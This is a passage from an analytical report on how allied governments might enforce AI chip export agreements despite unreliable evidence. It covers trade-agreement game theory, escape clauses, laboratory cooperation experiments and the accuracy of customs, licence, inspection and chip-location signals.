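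They can, for instance, let B withhold for one quarter while A delivers, and then resume trade immediately. This rule would fail if it relied on private evidence, because B would gain 2 from every alarm it invented. With an outside judge, A loses 3 and B gains 2, so the pair loses 1, compared with about 5 when a trade war follows.

A single one-sided quarter deters A only if the evidence is good. A gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 if punished, so the detection rate d must exceed the false alarm rate p by about 0.70, as when p = 5% and d = 76%. If each country's deliveries are tested separately with evidence this good, honest partners average about 2.95 per quarter out of a possible 3, compared with about 2.75 with the same false alarm rate and no judge.

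In Park's general result, the best punishment depends on the probability that the evidence triggers a punishment when both partners are keeping the agreement. If that probability is below a first threshold, the best punishment is one-sided and as short as possible. This threshold is 25% at δ = 0.5 and, by the formula, just under 10% at δ = 0.95. If the probability is above a second threshold, which lies between 1/3 and 1/2, the best punishment is a permanent tariff war. Between the two thresholds, the theorem does not determine how long the best punishment lasts.

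The partners can strengthen deterrence by punishing on weaker evidence or by punishing for longer. When punishments are rare, acting on weaker evidence is the more efficient way to add deterrence, so each punishment can stay short. When signals already trigger punishment every second or third period, relaxing the standard of evidence further adds little, so the partners have to lengthen punishments instead. In Park's numerical comparison, the judge brings large gains when the signals are fairly accurate and almost none when they are poor.

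The weakest assumption in these models is that the judge has the evidence. Governments often learn of breaches from companies, which may be harmed if their data become public. Park observes that foreign firms in American antidumping cases (investigations into whether imports are priced unfairly low) often accept excessive duties rather than hand over their cost figures. Chip designers and foundries guard their order books at least as closely. A judge who sees only what these companies choose to release may have much worse evidence than the ministries do.

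### The trouble with a free exception

A supplier may also have a permitted reason for a shortfall, such as a declared emergency. Many agreements include an *escape clause*, or safeguard, which lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions without being in breach.

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) analyzes when an escape clause is worth having. In the model, producers who compete with imports press their government for protection, and the strength of this pressure changes at random from period to period. Foreign governments may see that the pressure exists but cannot verify how strong it is. The governments agree on one tariff cap for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times.

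If a government can use the higher cap without giving anything up, having two caps is no better than having the best single cap. A government that wants a tariff above the normal cap will claim exceptional pressure so that the higher cap applies. A government that is content below the normal cap is not constrained by either, so only the higher cap binds. In the same way, if A promises 100,000 accelerators a quarter but only 60,000 in an emergency that it declares itself, it has in effect promised 60,000.

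The clause becomes useful once a claim has a cost, and Bagwell and Staiger examine three ways to impose one.

- **A fixed emergency tariff.** A government that invokes the clause must apply the higher tariff exactly, even if it would like a lower one. This puts off governments under moderate pressure, but those that do invoke the clause may restrict trade more than they want to.
- **A payment to the partner.** If the payment rises with the tariff in the right way, sufficiently patient governments can reach the tariffs that are best for the two of them jointly.
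- **A waiting period.** A government that uses the clause in one period cannot use it in the next. If governments are patient and all levels of pressure are equally likely, a slightly higher cap with a waiting period beats the best single cap.

With the waiting period, A can invoke the clause now only by giving up the right to invoke it next quarter. Suppose a real emergency has a 10% chance of occurring each quarter, and keeping chips at home is worth 20 to A in an emergency and 1 in an ordinary quarter. At δ = 0.95, the right A gives up is worth about 1.7. A therefore invokes the clause only in emergencies, and no inspector has to verify them.

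This result depends on pressure in one period being independent of pressure in the next, but emergencies in chip supply tend to last. If an earthquake stops a plant for three quarters and the waiting period is one quarter, the supplier would lose the exception while the plant was still down. The partners could instead let one declaration cover a whole emergency, followed by a wait of the same length, as the WTO's safeguard rules do. A supplier would then have a reason to prolong the emergency, though doing so would also lengthen the wait.

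### How much an exception should cost

If using an exception must carry a cost, that cost can be set too high or too low. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with political shocks. In each period, a government can cooperate, defect, or use the escape clause and pay a cost, k. A defection ends cooperation for good. If a government uses the clause and pays the cost, its partner does not retaliate, and normal trade resumes in the next period.

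A government cooperates when the temptation to restrict trade is smaller than k. When the temptation is larger, it incurs k and uses the escape clause, provided that k is no more than K, the most it would accept to stay in the agreement. If k is very low, governments use the clause all the time, and the agreement lasts but achieves little. If k is above K, no government ever uses the clause, and the first severe shock ends the agreement. This happens sooner or later unless shocks that large are impossible.

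K depends on what a government would lose by leaving, so it is higher for patient governments. If cooperation yields 3 per quarter and its collapse yields 1, the loss from a collapse is at most 38 at δ = 0.95, about 4.7 at δ = 0.7, and 2 at δ = 0.5. The price also has to exceed the ordinary temptation of 2, or A would escape every quarter. Patient allies therefore have a wide range of workable prices, but at δ = 0.5 there are none. Allies that expect their alliance to break up soon may therefore have no workable price for exceptions.

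Rosendorff and Milner support their account with the record of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose rules the WTO took over in 1995. Governments invoked its escape clause, which required them to compensate their partners or face retaliation, about 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used antidumping measures, which carried no such requirement, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The difference fits the theory, but the two measures also have different legal tests, so the requirement may not be the only reason for it.

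A government accepts the penalty openly and without being forced, because it wants to stay in the agreement. The institution only tells the other members that the government has done so. This arrangement also makes an agreement easier to sign, since a government that cannot predict its own domestic politics risks less by joining.

The model's weakest assumption is that the two countries are identical. Each tolerates the other's use of the escape clause because it may want to use the clause itself later. A country that buys accelerators and exports nothing scarce has little use for a right to withhold exports, so it has less reason to tolerate a supplier that uses that right. Rosendorff and Milner note that a country that absorbs shocks easily would want a high penalty for using the clause, while one that lobbies can readily capture would want a low penalty. They leave bargaining between unequal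 countries to later work.

### A judge who may be wrong

A rule that penalizes every exception treats a government in real difficulty the same as one that lies about it. Under the GATT rule, a country that invoked the escape clause without agreeing on compensation faced equivalent retaliation whatever its reasons. Beshkar (2009), in *Trade Skirmishes and Safeguards*, asks whether a fallible arbitrator can do better. In the model, when a government claims to be under heavy pressure and raises a tariff, a panel investigates and judges the claim correctly with probability γ. The partner may retaliate only if the panel rejects the claim.

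A government that makes a false claim then faces retaliation with probability γ (the detection rate), and one that makes an honest claim faces it with probability 1 − γ (the false alarm rate). Suppose a government gains 1 from a false claim and loses 1.5 from retaliation. Automatic retaliation deters false claims, but an honest claimant also loses 1.5 every time. A panel that is right 90% of the time still deters false claims, since the expected loss is 1.35, and an honest claimant loses only 0.15 on average. If the panel is right 60% of the time, the expected loss from a false claim is 0.9, so the government makes the claim anyway.

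In Beshkar's model, retaliation has to match the size of the original measure, so the partners cannot raise the penalty to make up for an inaccurate panel. They have to discourage lying by narrowing the gap between the normal tariff and the emergency tariff. If the panel is inaccurate enough, the gap closes and no exception remains. Governments therefore do better with automatic retaliation when the panel's accuracy is below a critical level between 1/2 and 1. Above that level they do better with the panel, because they retaliate less often and can allow more generous exceptions.

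"Better" here means better for the governments' own political aims, which give extra weight to the producers who lobby them. Beshkar finds that if consumers and producers count equally, automatic retaliation is better at any level of accuracy short of perfect, because it keeps emergency tariffs lower. For a chip agreement, the governments' measure predicts what they would sign but is a poor guide to whether hospitals and universities that need computing capacity would benefit.

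Even though a panel cannot enforce anything, it has another advantage. When it is just accurate enough that the systems with and without it are equally valuable, the system with the panel holds together among less patient governments. A government under real pressure is the most likely to walk out, and it has less reason to do so if it can usually use the escape clause without facing retaliation.

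Beshkar also finds that governments gain when a highly accurate panel accepts some claims it doubts, because they still have reason to be honest and they avoid some retaliation. If the panel is inaccurate, they gain when it sometimes rejects claims it believes, because this deters false claims. An allied chip panel working from incomplete company records would be inaccurate, at least at first, so it would have to put the burden of proof on the supplier.

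All of this assumes that a tariff under the escape clause is the only way to restrict trade. Beshkar acknowledges that governments also have antidumping duties, negotiated export limits and hidden barriers. In chip trade, a ministry that does not want to defend an emergency before a panel can instead delay export licences for four months. The partner must then infer a hidden restriction from a poor signal, as in Park's model.

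### Paying for the harm

One tradition in legal theory defends *efficient breach*, a contract law term for breaking a promise when the breaker can compensate the other side in full and still come out ahead. Suppose country A has promised country B 20,000 accelerators that are worth 6 to B and, in an emergency, 10 to A. If A keeps them and pays B 6, B is no worse off and A gains 4. A penalty of 12 would make A ship the chips to B even though they are worth more to A.

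The legal scholars Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes applied this idea to trade disputes in 2002. In a passage that Park quotes, they argue that retaliation had become excessive towards the end of the GATT period, and that the WTO's main innovation was to have arbitrators limit its size. Under this limit, called the *equivalence standard*, retaliation may not exceed the trade harm the victim suffered.

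Such a limit works for a breach that everyone can see, but it can be too low for a hidden one, as the formula for L implies. With p = 5% and d = 60%, a hidden diversion raises the chance that A has to pay by 55 percentage points, so a payment of 6 adds only 3.3 to A's expected costs. A would then divert the chips whenever they were worth more than 3.3 to it, although B loses 6. The payment would have to be about 10.9 to raise the expected cost to 6. This gives allies a reason to respond more mildly to a partner that announces a shortfall than to one that conceals it, even if the same chips are missing.

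Governments also rarely compensate one another in cash. As Beshkar points out, the usual remedy is for the victim to raise its own trade barriers, which shrinks trade further and destroys part of the value it is supposed to transfer. In a chip agreement, the supplier could deliver the missing accelerators later or give the buyer priority in the next quarter, which would be closer to real compensation.

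Park gives a different reason for limited retaliation, which is that short, one-sided punishments can be the most efficient way to deter cheating when the evidence is good. Under the efficient-breach view, a country may keep withholding supplies as long as it accepts the penalty, whereas under the deterrence view the penalty is meant to bring it back into compliance. If an agreement limits retaliation without specifying which purpose the limit serves, the partners will have to argue about whether a supplier may accept the penalty and keep withholding.

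### Threats that both sides would rather cancel

Park and Beshkar both summarise an objection to dispute procedures that the economist Rodney Ludema raised in 2001. The procedures encourage governments to talk before anyone retaliates, but if a punishment hurts both sides, both will want to call it off when the time comes. Under the three-quarter suspension that deters cheating when p = 5% and d = 60%, each side gets 1 per quarter but could get 3 by calling it off. If they can easily renegotiate, they will, and A, knowing this in advance, has nothing to fear from cheating. Only weaker punishments remain credible, and they support less cooperation.

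Park replies that Ludema's model assumes each side can see exactly what the other does. When evidence is imperfect, even honest partners sometimes punish each other, so they want punishments to be mild in any case. A judge makes milder punishments possible. This answers part of the objection, but even mild punishments have to be carried out.

One-sided punishments are less likely to be renegotiated away than mutual ones. If B withholds for a quarter while A delivers, B gets 5 instead of 3, so B has no reason to cancel the punishment unless A offers something equally good, in which case A still bears a loss. Klimenko, Ramey and Watson (2007), whose work Beshkar also describes, see the dispute body itself as the remedy, because it stops governments from ignoring past violations. Allies can discuss why a shipment fell short without weakening deterrence, but discussing whether to carry out a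 response that the agreement already prescribes does weaken it.

### From tariffs to export restrictions

The argument about exceptions that carry no penalty applies to chips almost unchanged, because it depends only on one side knowing its own needs better than the other does. A government's claim of a shortage or a security risk is at least as hard to check as a claim of political pressure. The argument for a penalty that is neither too low nor too high also applies, because it depends on the value of staying in the agreement, not on what is traded.

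Private punishment changes more when the sanction is an export restriction instead of a tariff. A government that starts a tariff war on private evidence collects tariff revenue and gets better import prices for a while, which makes it willing to act. A government that stops its own exports loses sales, and it gains only if the goods are scarce at home or the restriction raises the price of what it still sells. In a glut, B's government and its chemical companies would lose from the first day of withholding chemicals, so the government would tend to ignore a breach by A. False accusations would be rare, but little would deter A from breaching. In a shortage, the initial gain is large, and B's government is again tempted to invent a breach. A public finding helps in both situations because it obliges a reluctant government to respond and leaves an eager one without an excuse to retaliate when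 there was no breach.

Retaliation of equal size is harder to apply to chip agreements. Beshkar assumes that the victim can always raise a tariff on some import industry. A country that buys accelerators may have nothing comparable to withhold, and if it does have something, such as a rare chemical, withholding it may do far more damage than the missing chips did. The victim may then have no way to make a response of the size the equivalence standard allows.

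The models are least informative about goods that the buyer cannot replace. Beshkar, like Bagwell and Staiger, assumes conditions under which some trade always continues, and Park excludes strategies that stop it. In these models a tariff raises a good's price and reduces the exporter's sales, so the harm grows smoothly with the size of the barrier. A cutoff of accelerators, or of spare parts for a lithography machine, can do little damage until stocks run out and a great deal afterward. The harm may exceed any payment the supplier would offer, which undermines the idea of compensating the victim in full. Efficient breach is a poor guide for a component with a single source, though it is a reasonable one for older chips that several countries make.

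A later model, in Beshkar and Bond's *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (2017), suggests how to treat the two kinds of good differently. It assumes that outsiders can verify a government's claim of need, but at a cost. An agreement can then allow flexibility through either a high cap, below which each government chooses its tariff freely, or a low cap, which a government may exceed only after an investigation. The more harm a country's tariffs do abroad, the more the best agreement relies on the low cap and the investigation. They find the same pattern among WTO members, where caps are lower and safeguards more frequent for importers with more power over world prices.

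The model does not cover exports, but extending it to them turns the cap into a guaranteed minimum quantity. For chips that buyers can find elsewhere, allies could set the minimum well below normal shipments and let the supplier vary deliveries above it without explanation. For accelerators or machine parts that come from a single source, they would set the minimum close to normal shipments and let the supplier go below it only after someone had checked the reason.

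## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with errors

The models so far assume that partners calculate perfectly. To learn how people respond to doubtful evidence, economists pair volunteers anonymously over computers and pay them to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which some defections are accidental. They set the accident rate and record every choice, so they know which defections were deliberate.

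### A partner's first defection

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran 18 sessions at Harvard with 384 volunteers. After every round, the game continued with probability 7/8, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.875. Otherwise, each player moved on to a new partner. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4.

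The computer reversed each chosen move with a fixed probability, which was 1/8 at all four ratios. Controls at the highest ratio used error rates of 1/16 and zero. Players knew the error rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they never learned whether a partner's defection was intended. Country B is in much the same position when it counts 80,000 accelerators, except that it doesn't know the error rate.

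The table gives the results for the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated just after the partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | under 30% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
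| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

(For the entry "under 30%", Fudenberg and colleagues print both 17% and 29%.)

At a ratio of 1.5, no cooperative strategy is stable against self-interested players, and cooperation was much rarer than at the higher ratios. An error rate of 1/16 did not significantly reduce cooperation compared with no errors, but a rate of 1/8 cut it to 59%.

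Errors also made players more lenient. In games with errors and a ratio of 2 or more, 63–77% of players kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in comparable games without errors, including two earlier experiments. Many players said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to an error.

### What the strategies earned

The experimenters could see the players' moves but not the strategies behind them, so they estimated which mixture of 20 candidate strategies would most probably have produced those moves. When the error rate was 1/8, no strategy had a share above 30% at any ratio.

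At the highest ratio with an error rate of 1/8, about 23% of players always defected. Another 20% played *tit-for-two-tats*, which defects only after two defections in a row, and 12% played a version that then punishes for two rounds. Only 7% played ordinary tit-for-tat, and nobody appeared to use Pavlov, which switches moves after a low payoff.

Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated what each strategy would earn against the mixture of players in its treatment. The table shows points per game, with 30 points worth a dollar. *Grim* defects in every later round once either side has defected, and *lenient grim* does so only after three consecutive rounds with a defection.

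| Strategy | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2.5 | Ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Two defections, then two rounds of punishment | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Lenient grim | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |

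At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, punishing forever after one defection earned 19% less than tit-for-two-tats, and always defecting earned 29% less. Ordinary tit-for-tat earned only 2% less. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against an unlimited response to one bad signal than for waiting until a second. Tit-for-tat did well partly because most of its partners were lenient and did not retaliate in turn. Two tit-for-tat players would still fall into alternating retaliation after a single late shipment.

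When the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation was 1.5, always defecting earned the most, and the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much. An ally that gains little from an agreement may therefore take advantage of a patient partner.

The example payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are closest to the treatment with a ratio of 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives 4, 2, 0 and −1, while the treatment paid 4, 2, 0 and −2. Players in that treatment were lenient but seldom forgiving. About 28% waited for three bad rounds and 18% for two, and then stopped cooperating permanently. Strategies of this kind did as well as any that players used, but the estimates cannot separate permanent punishment from punishment lasting three or more rounds. Permanent punishments were also brief, because a game had only seven more rounds to run on average.

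A lenient rule can be exploited. Suppose A breaches every other quarter, and B responds only to two breaches in a row. Without errors, B never responds, so A alternates between 5 and 3, an average of 4. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this kind of exploitation made tit-for-two-tats unstable in every treatment. At benefit-to-cost ratios of 2.5 and 4, a strategy that defected once at the start and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned slightly more than any strategy in use, although nobody seems to have played it.

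Four years later, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 11, and effects averaged about two thirds of their original size. From the Harvard experiment, they retested only the result that cooperation is higher at a ratio of 2 than at 1.5, not the findings on leniency, forgiveness and earnings. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this retest as successful.

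### Shared and private signals

*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) supports the finding on leniency, but with perception errors rather than the implementation errors used at Harvard. In the experiment, 206 people at New York University played games that continued after each round with probability 0.9. Moves were always carried out as chosen, but in two of the three treatments each player saw only a signal of the partner's move, which was wrong 10% of the time.

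Under *perfect* monitoring, players saw each other's actual moves. Under *public* monitoring, both players saw both signals, so each knew what the other had seen. Under *private* monitoring, each saw only the signal about their partner. Average payoffs were the same in all three conditions, with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3.8.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds, last four games | 46% | 58% | 46% |
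| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Surprisingly, players cooperated as often under private monitoring as when they saw everything, even though in theory cooperation under private monitoring requires finely balanced random strategies. The 12-point gap between public and private signals was not statistically significant, but with only four sessions per treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. *Private Monitoring Revisited*, a later comparison, reports more cooperation with public signals than with private ones only where the benefit-to-cost ratio was low.

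These results are more encouraging than Park's model, in which private evidence tightly limits punishment. Laboratory players even faced a harder task than Park's governments, because a partner could mistake a punishment for a defection, whereas a government can announce a suspension. Shared evidence probably matters most for agreements whose benefits barely exceed their costs.

Players here cooperated more when they saw noisy public signals than when they saw the actual moves. The effect of noise depends on the kind of signal. In a 2009 experiment that Aoyagi and colleagues describe, the signal could take any value on a scale, and cooperation fell as noise increased. As the signal became noisier, players there also waited for a worse signal before punishing and accepted a less good one before resuming cooperation. In the published version of their own study (2019), Aoyagi and colleagues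 conclude that such changes in strategy reduce the losses that noise causes.

The most common cooperative strategy under private monitoring, with an estimated share of about 20%, was a running tally. The tally starts at zero, goes up by one after a good signal and down by one after a bad signal, and stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates as long as it is not negative. This strategy resembles the running score in *Test-then-Punish*, but it gives good and bad signals equal weight. If a partner cooperates first and then defects every other round, the tally alternates between 1 and 0, so the player never punishes them. By contrast, in the earlier example of the running score, two alarms with one clean quarter between them would take the score to about 60, past the threshold of 20.

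### Messages and second chances

Allies can also explain their intentions. An earlier experiment by Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) let players see what their partner had intended as well as what happened. Aoyagi and colleagues report that, with this information, players mostly ignored accidents. For chips, an approved export licence gives similar evidence of intent, because it shows that the government meant the shipment to go even if it arrives late.

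A partner can usually state its intentions but not prove them. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players send free, non-binding messages stating their intended move. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. Messaging increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when those returns were low.

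An ally's explanation for a shortfall therefore deserves some weight but is not conclusive. A channel for explanations may also make things worse where the partners have little to gain from the agreement. However, a ministry's explanation comes with documents that the partner can check, unlike the players' messages, which stated a plan for a single move.

Partners who can talk may also agree to drop a punishment, which is Ludema's objection to dispute procedures. Aoyagi and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti that compared *renegotiation-proofness*, the requirement that partners never want to cancel a punishment together, with efficiency. Its players saw a noisy public signal that was either good or bad, and they were more lenient and more forgiving than players who saw each other's moves. This could come from renegotiation, in which partners cancel a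 punishment and go back to cooperating, or from players wanting to repair an accident. Forgiving behaviour alone therefore cannot show that a threat no longer deters.

### Groups of partners

Chip agreements increasingly involve many governments, and leniency has a drawback in groups that it does not have in pairs. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) put players in groups of twelve for at least 25 rounds. Each player made the same move toward all current partners and saw each partner's last five actions. At times, some players could break a link with a partner or propose a new one.

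Cooperation fell significantly when recorded actions might not match intentions. When players could change partners often, this uncertainty also made them slower to drop partners with poor records and more willing to link up with such players. Defectors stayed connected to cooperators, and the clusters of reliable players that form under certainty did not appear. Players also became more likely to defect after a long run of cooperation, apparently because others might take the defection for an accident. The concern that a partner could build up a good record before cheating therefore has some experimental support.

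Harsher punishment may not help when cooperation is observed with errors. In a 2012 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner, groups of three contributed to a common fund, and some groups could pay to punish individual members. When contributions were observed with errors, the option to punish reduced players' earnings, net of the costs of punishing. Camerer and colleagues chose this as the study's central result for their replication project.

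### From volunteers to governments

After the repeated games in the Harvard experiments, each player divided money with a stranger who had no say in the matter. Generosity in this task did not predict leniency in the games, and Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that players were lenient mainly because it served their interests. This makes the results more relevant to governments, because those that care only about their own gains would have the same reason to be lenient.

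The players' skill is a poorer guide to how governments would act. They earned about $22 a session and took 1.3 seconds on average to choose a move. Nearly a quarter always defected at the highest ratio, where that strategy performed worst, and some never cooperated often enough to discover their mistake. A ministry with weeks to decide would probably avoid that error. It would also be more likely to notice that it could breach every other quarter without a response, a strategy hardly any volunteer tried.

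Both experiments gave the two players identical payoffs, so they provide no evidence about a buyer that gets all its accelerators from one ally and has little to withhold in return. A player whose game went badly also got a new partner within minutes, while a country cannot replace the only maker of the lithography machines it uses.

The experiments also leave out domestic politics. Players did not have to justify overlooking a defection, but a minister who overlooks a missing shipment may face a hostile parliament and angry companies. Leniency is therefore likely to be harder for governments than for volunteers, at least when the shortfall is public. Allies also share defence and trade ties that anonymous players lack, which may make a quarrel more damaging and forgiveness easier.

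The known error rate may be the most important difference between these experiments and chip agreements. With a rate of 1/8, a defection was seven times as likely to appear when the partner intended it as when the partner did not. Waiting for two bad signals in a row caused little delay. A player who always meant to defect would produce two in a row after about 2.4 rounds on average, and one who always meant to cooperate only after 72. If an ally's test catches just 30% of breaches, a partner that breaches every quarter will set off two alarms in a row only after about 14 quarters on average, or three and a half years.

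## How reliable the evidence of a chip or compute breach is

Governments don't know how often the signals they use to judge one another's conduct in chip trade are wrong, whereas volunteers in the Harvard experiment knew that one move in eight would go wrong. Nobody has published a false alarm rate or a detection rate for these signals, though researchers have begun to test chip location checks on a small scale.

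A supplier promises to deliver, and a buyer often promises that its chips will not end up in a third country, usually China. Delivery and licence records are mainly evidence of whether the supplier kept its promise, while inspections and location checks are mainly evidence of whether the buyer did. Most of the published figures concern the buyer's promise, because the United States polices it.

| Signal | What it measures | Who sees it | How late | Innocent events that look the same |
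|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery and customs data | Goods crossing a border | Each country's own customs service | Days for ministries, months for outsiders | Late ships, differing customs codes, goods in transit |
| Licence records | Whether and when a government approved an export | The agency and the applicant | About two months in the US | Backlogs, shutdowns, new rules |
| End-use inspections | Whether goods are where the buyer said | The inspecting government | Sometimes years after shipment | A closed office, a refused visit, lost paperwork |
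| Company reports | Stock and customers, by the company's own account | The company and its regulator | Up to six months | Chips in storage or repair, clerical errors |
| Intelligence and press reports | Fragments of a deal | One service or one newspaper | Months to years | Rumours, deals that fell through |
| Chip location checks | How far a chip can be from a known server | The operator, and perhaps the chip designer | Almost none once the chip is running | Slow networks, chips switched off |

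### Deliveries and licences

American exporters file the details of each shipment electronically before it leaves. Customs, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can read these filings. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the filings are closed to the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

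Outsiders can still compare two countries' published totals for the same trade. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could also arise if servers only passed through a Malaysian port, or if the two customs services classified the same goods differently. Without an error rate for such comparisons, nobody can tell how large a gap to expect without smuggling.

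Licence delays are no easier to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews that year. At that speed, an application that arrives in the second month of a quarter leads to a delivery in the next quarter. The bureau gives only the average, so an ally that has waited four months cannot tell whether such a wait is rare.

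New rules also cause delays. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026) quotes a server company's sales executive who said that honest, fully screened customers in Malaysia now faced another layer of compliance. Commercial decisions also affect supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal 2026) summarises a report in The Information that Nvidia can reclaim chips when the data centre meant to house them runs late. In each case the buyer's country receives fewer chips than it expected, although no government has broken a promise.

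### Inspections that end without an answer

In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as the licence allows. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 after shipment. Its annual report does not include the number of buyers that passed. An August 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on these checks (Akin, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025), so better figures may follow.

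The most detailed results come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). It covers 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. Officials had picked shipments they thought risky, and the checks were not on AI chips.

- 544 were favourable.
- 38 were unfavourable, meaning that the officer found signs of a violation.
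- 94, or 14%, were *unverified*, meaning that the officer could not complete the check.

An officer may fail to complete a check because the buyer refuses to cooperate or because nobody can find its office. If a government treats only unfavourable results as alarms, 6% of these visits count as alarms. If it also includes unverified results, 20% do. The alarm rate therefore depends more on how the government classes unfinished visits than on what the officers found.

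None of these shares is an error rate. Measuring how often inspectors pass a buyer who has cheated would require reinspecting a sample of favourable cases, but the auditors reviewed records instead. They found supporting documents missing from the bureau's system in 111 of 157 files (71%), though staff later produced papers for 79 of those files.

Inspections also come late. One specialist searched for shipments 12 months old, and another went back as far as five years. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases it opened on exports to Russia and Belarus, and a case generally takes four to five years. If allies punished only after a case closed, sixteen or more quarters could pass between breach and response. With a quarterly discount factor of δ = 0.95, a loss sixteen quarters away deters less than half as much as an immediate one.

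Coverage limits detection even more than accuracy does. The same office's second audit that year, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counted 642 post-shipment checks on 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. In fiscal year 2024, about one export in 10,000 was checked. Ninety-nine checks were still open in the system, including 23 that officials had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. When checks are this rare, d is low for the programme as a whole even if inspectors never make mistakes, although targeting raises it by an unknown amount.

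### Company reports and estimates of diversion

Companies know more than inspectors do, but they report on themselves. Data centres that hold a special BIS authorisation must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, so their figures can be six months old. Figures from different sources may also disagree. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage or at sites outside the catalogue. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

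Intelligence services publish almost nothing about chips. The nearest public substitute is evidence from indictments and journalists, which Epoch AI used to estimate how much computing capacity smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 *H100-equivalents*, a unit that measures computing capacity relative to one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's median estimate, which allows for false allegations and undetected cases, is 660,000. The table compares this with earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk, with 90% ranges in brackets.

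| H100-equivalents | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's model assumes values for two quantities that resemble d and p. It assumes that investigators and reporters detect about 25% of diversion, a figure that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range is 10–80% in the text and 10–60% in a footnote. The model also assumes that about 80% of what the allegations report is accurate. This does not mean that p is 20%, because the 80% is the chance that a breach was real given an allegation.

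These estimates also provide little evidence about allied governments. Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but an allegation against a Singaporean company is not an allegation that the government knew.

### Chip location checks

A *delay-based* check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times how long it takes to get back an answer that identifies the chip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time puts the chip at most about 100 km away. The check can therefore "rule out that the chip is further away", as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but it cannot show where within that radius the chip is.

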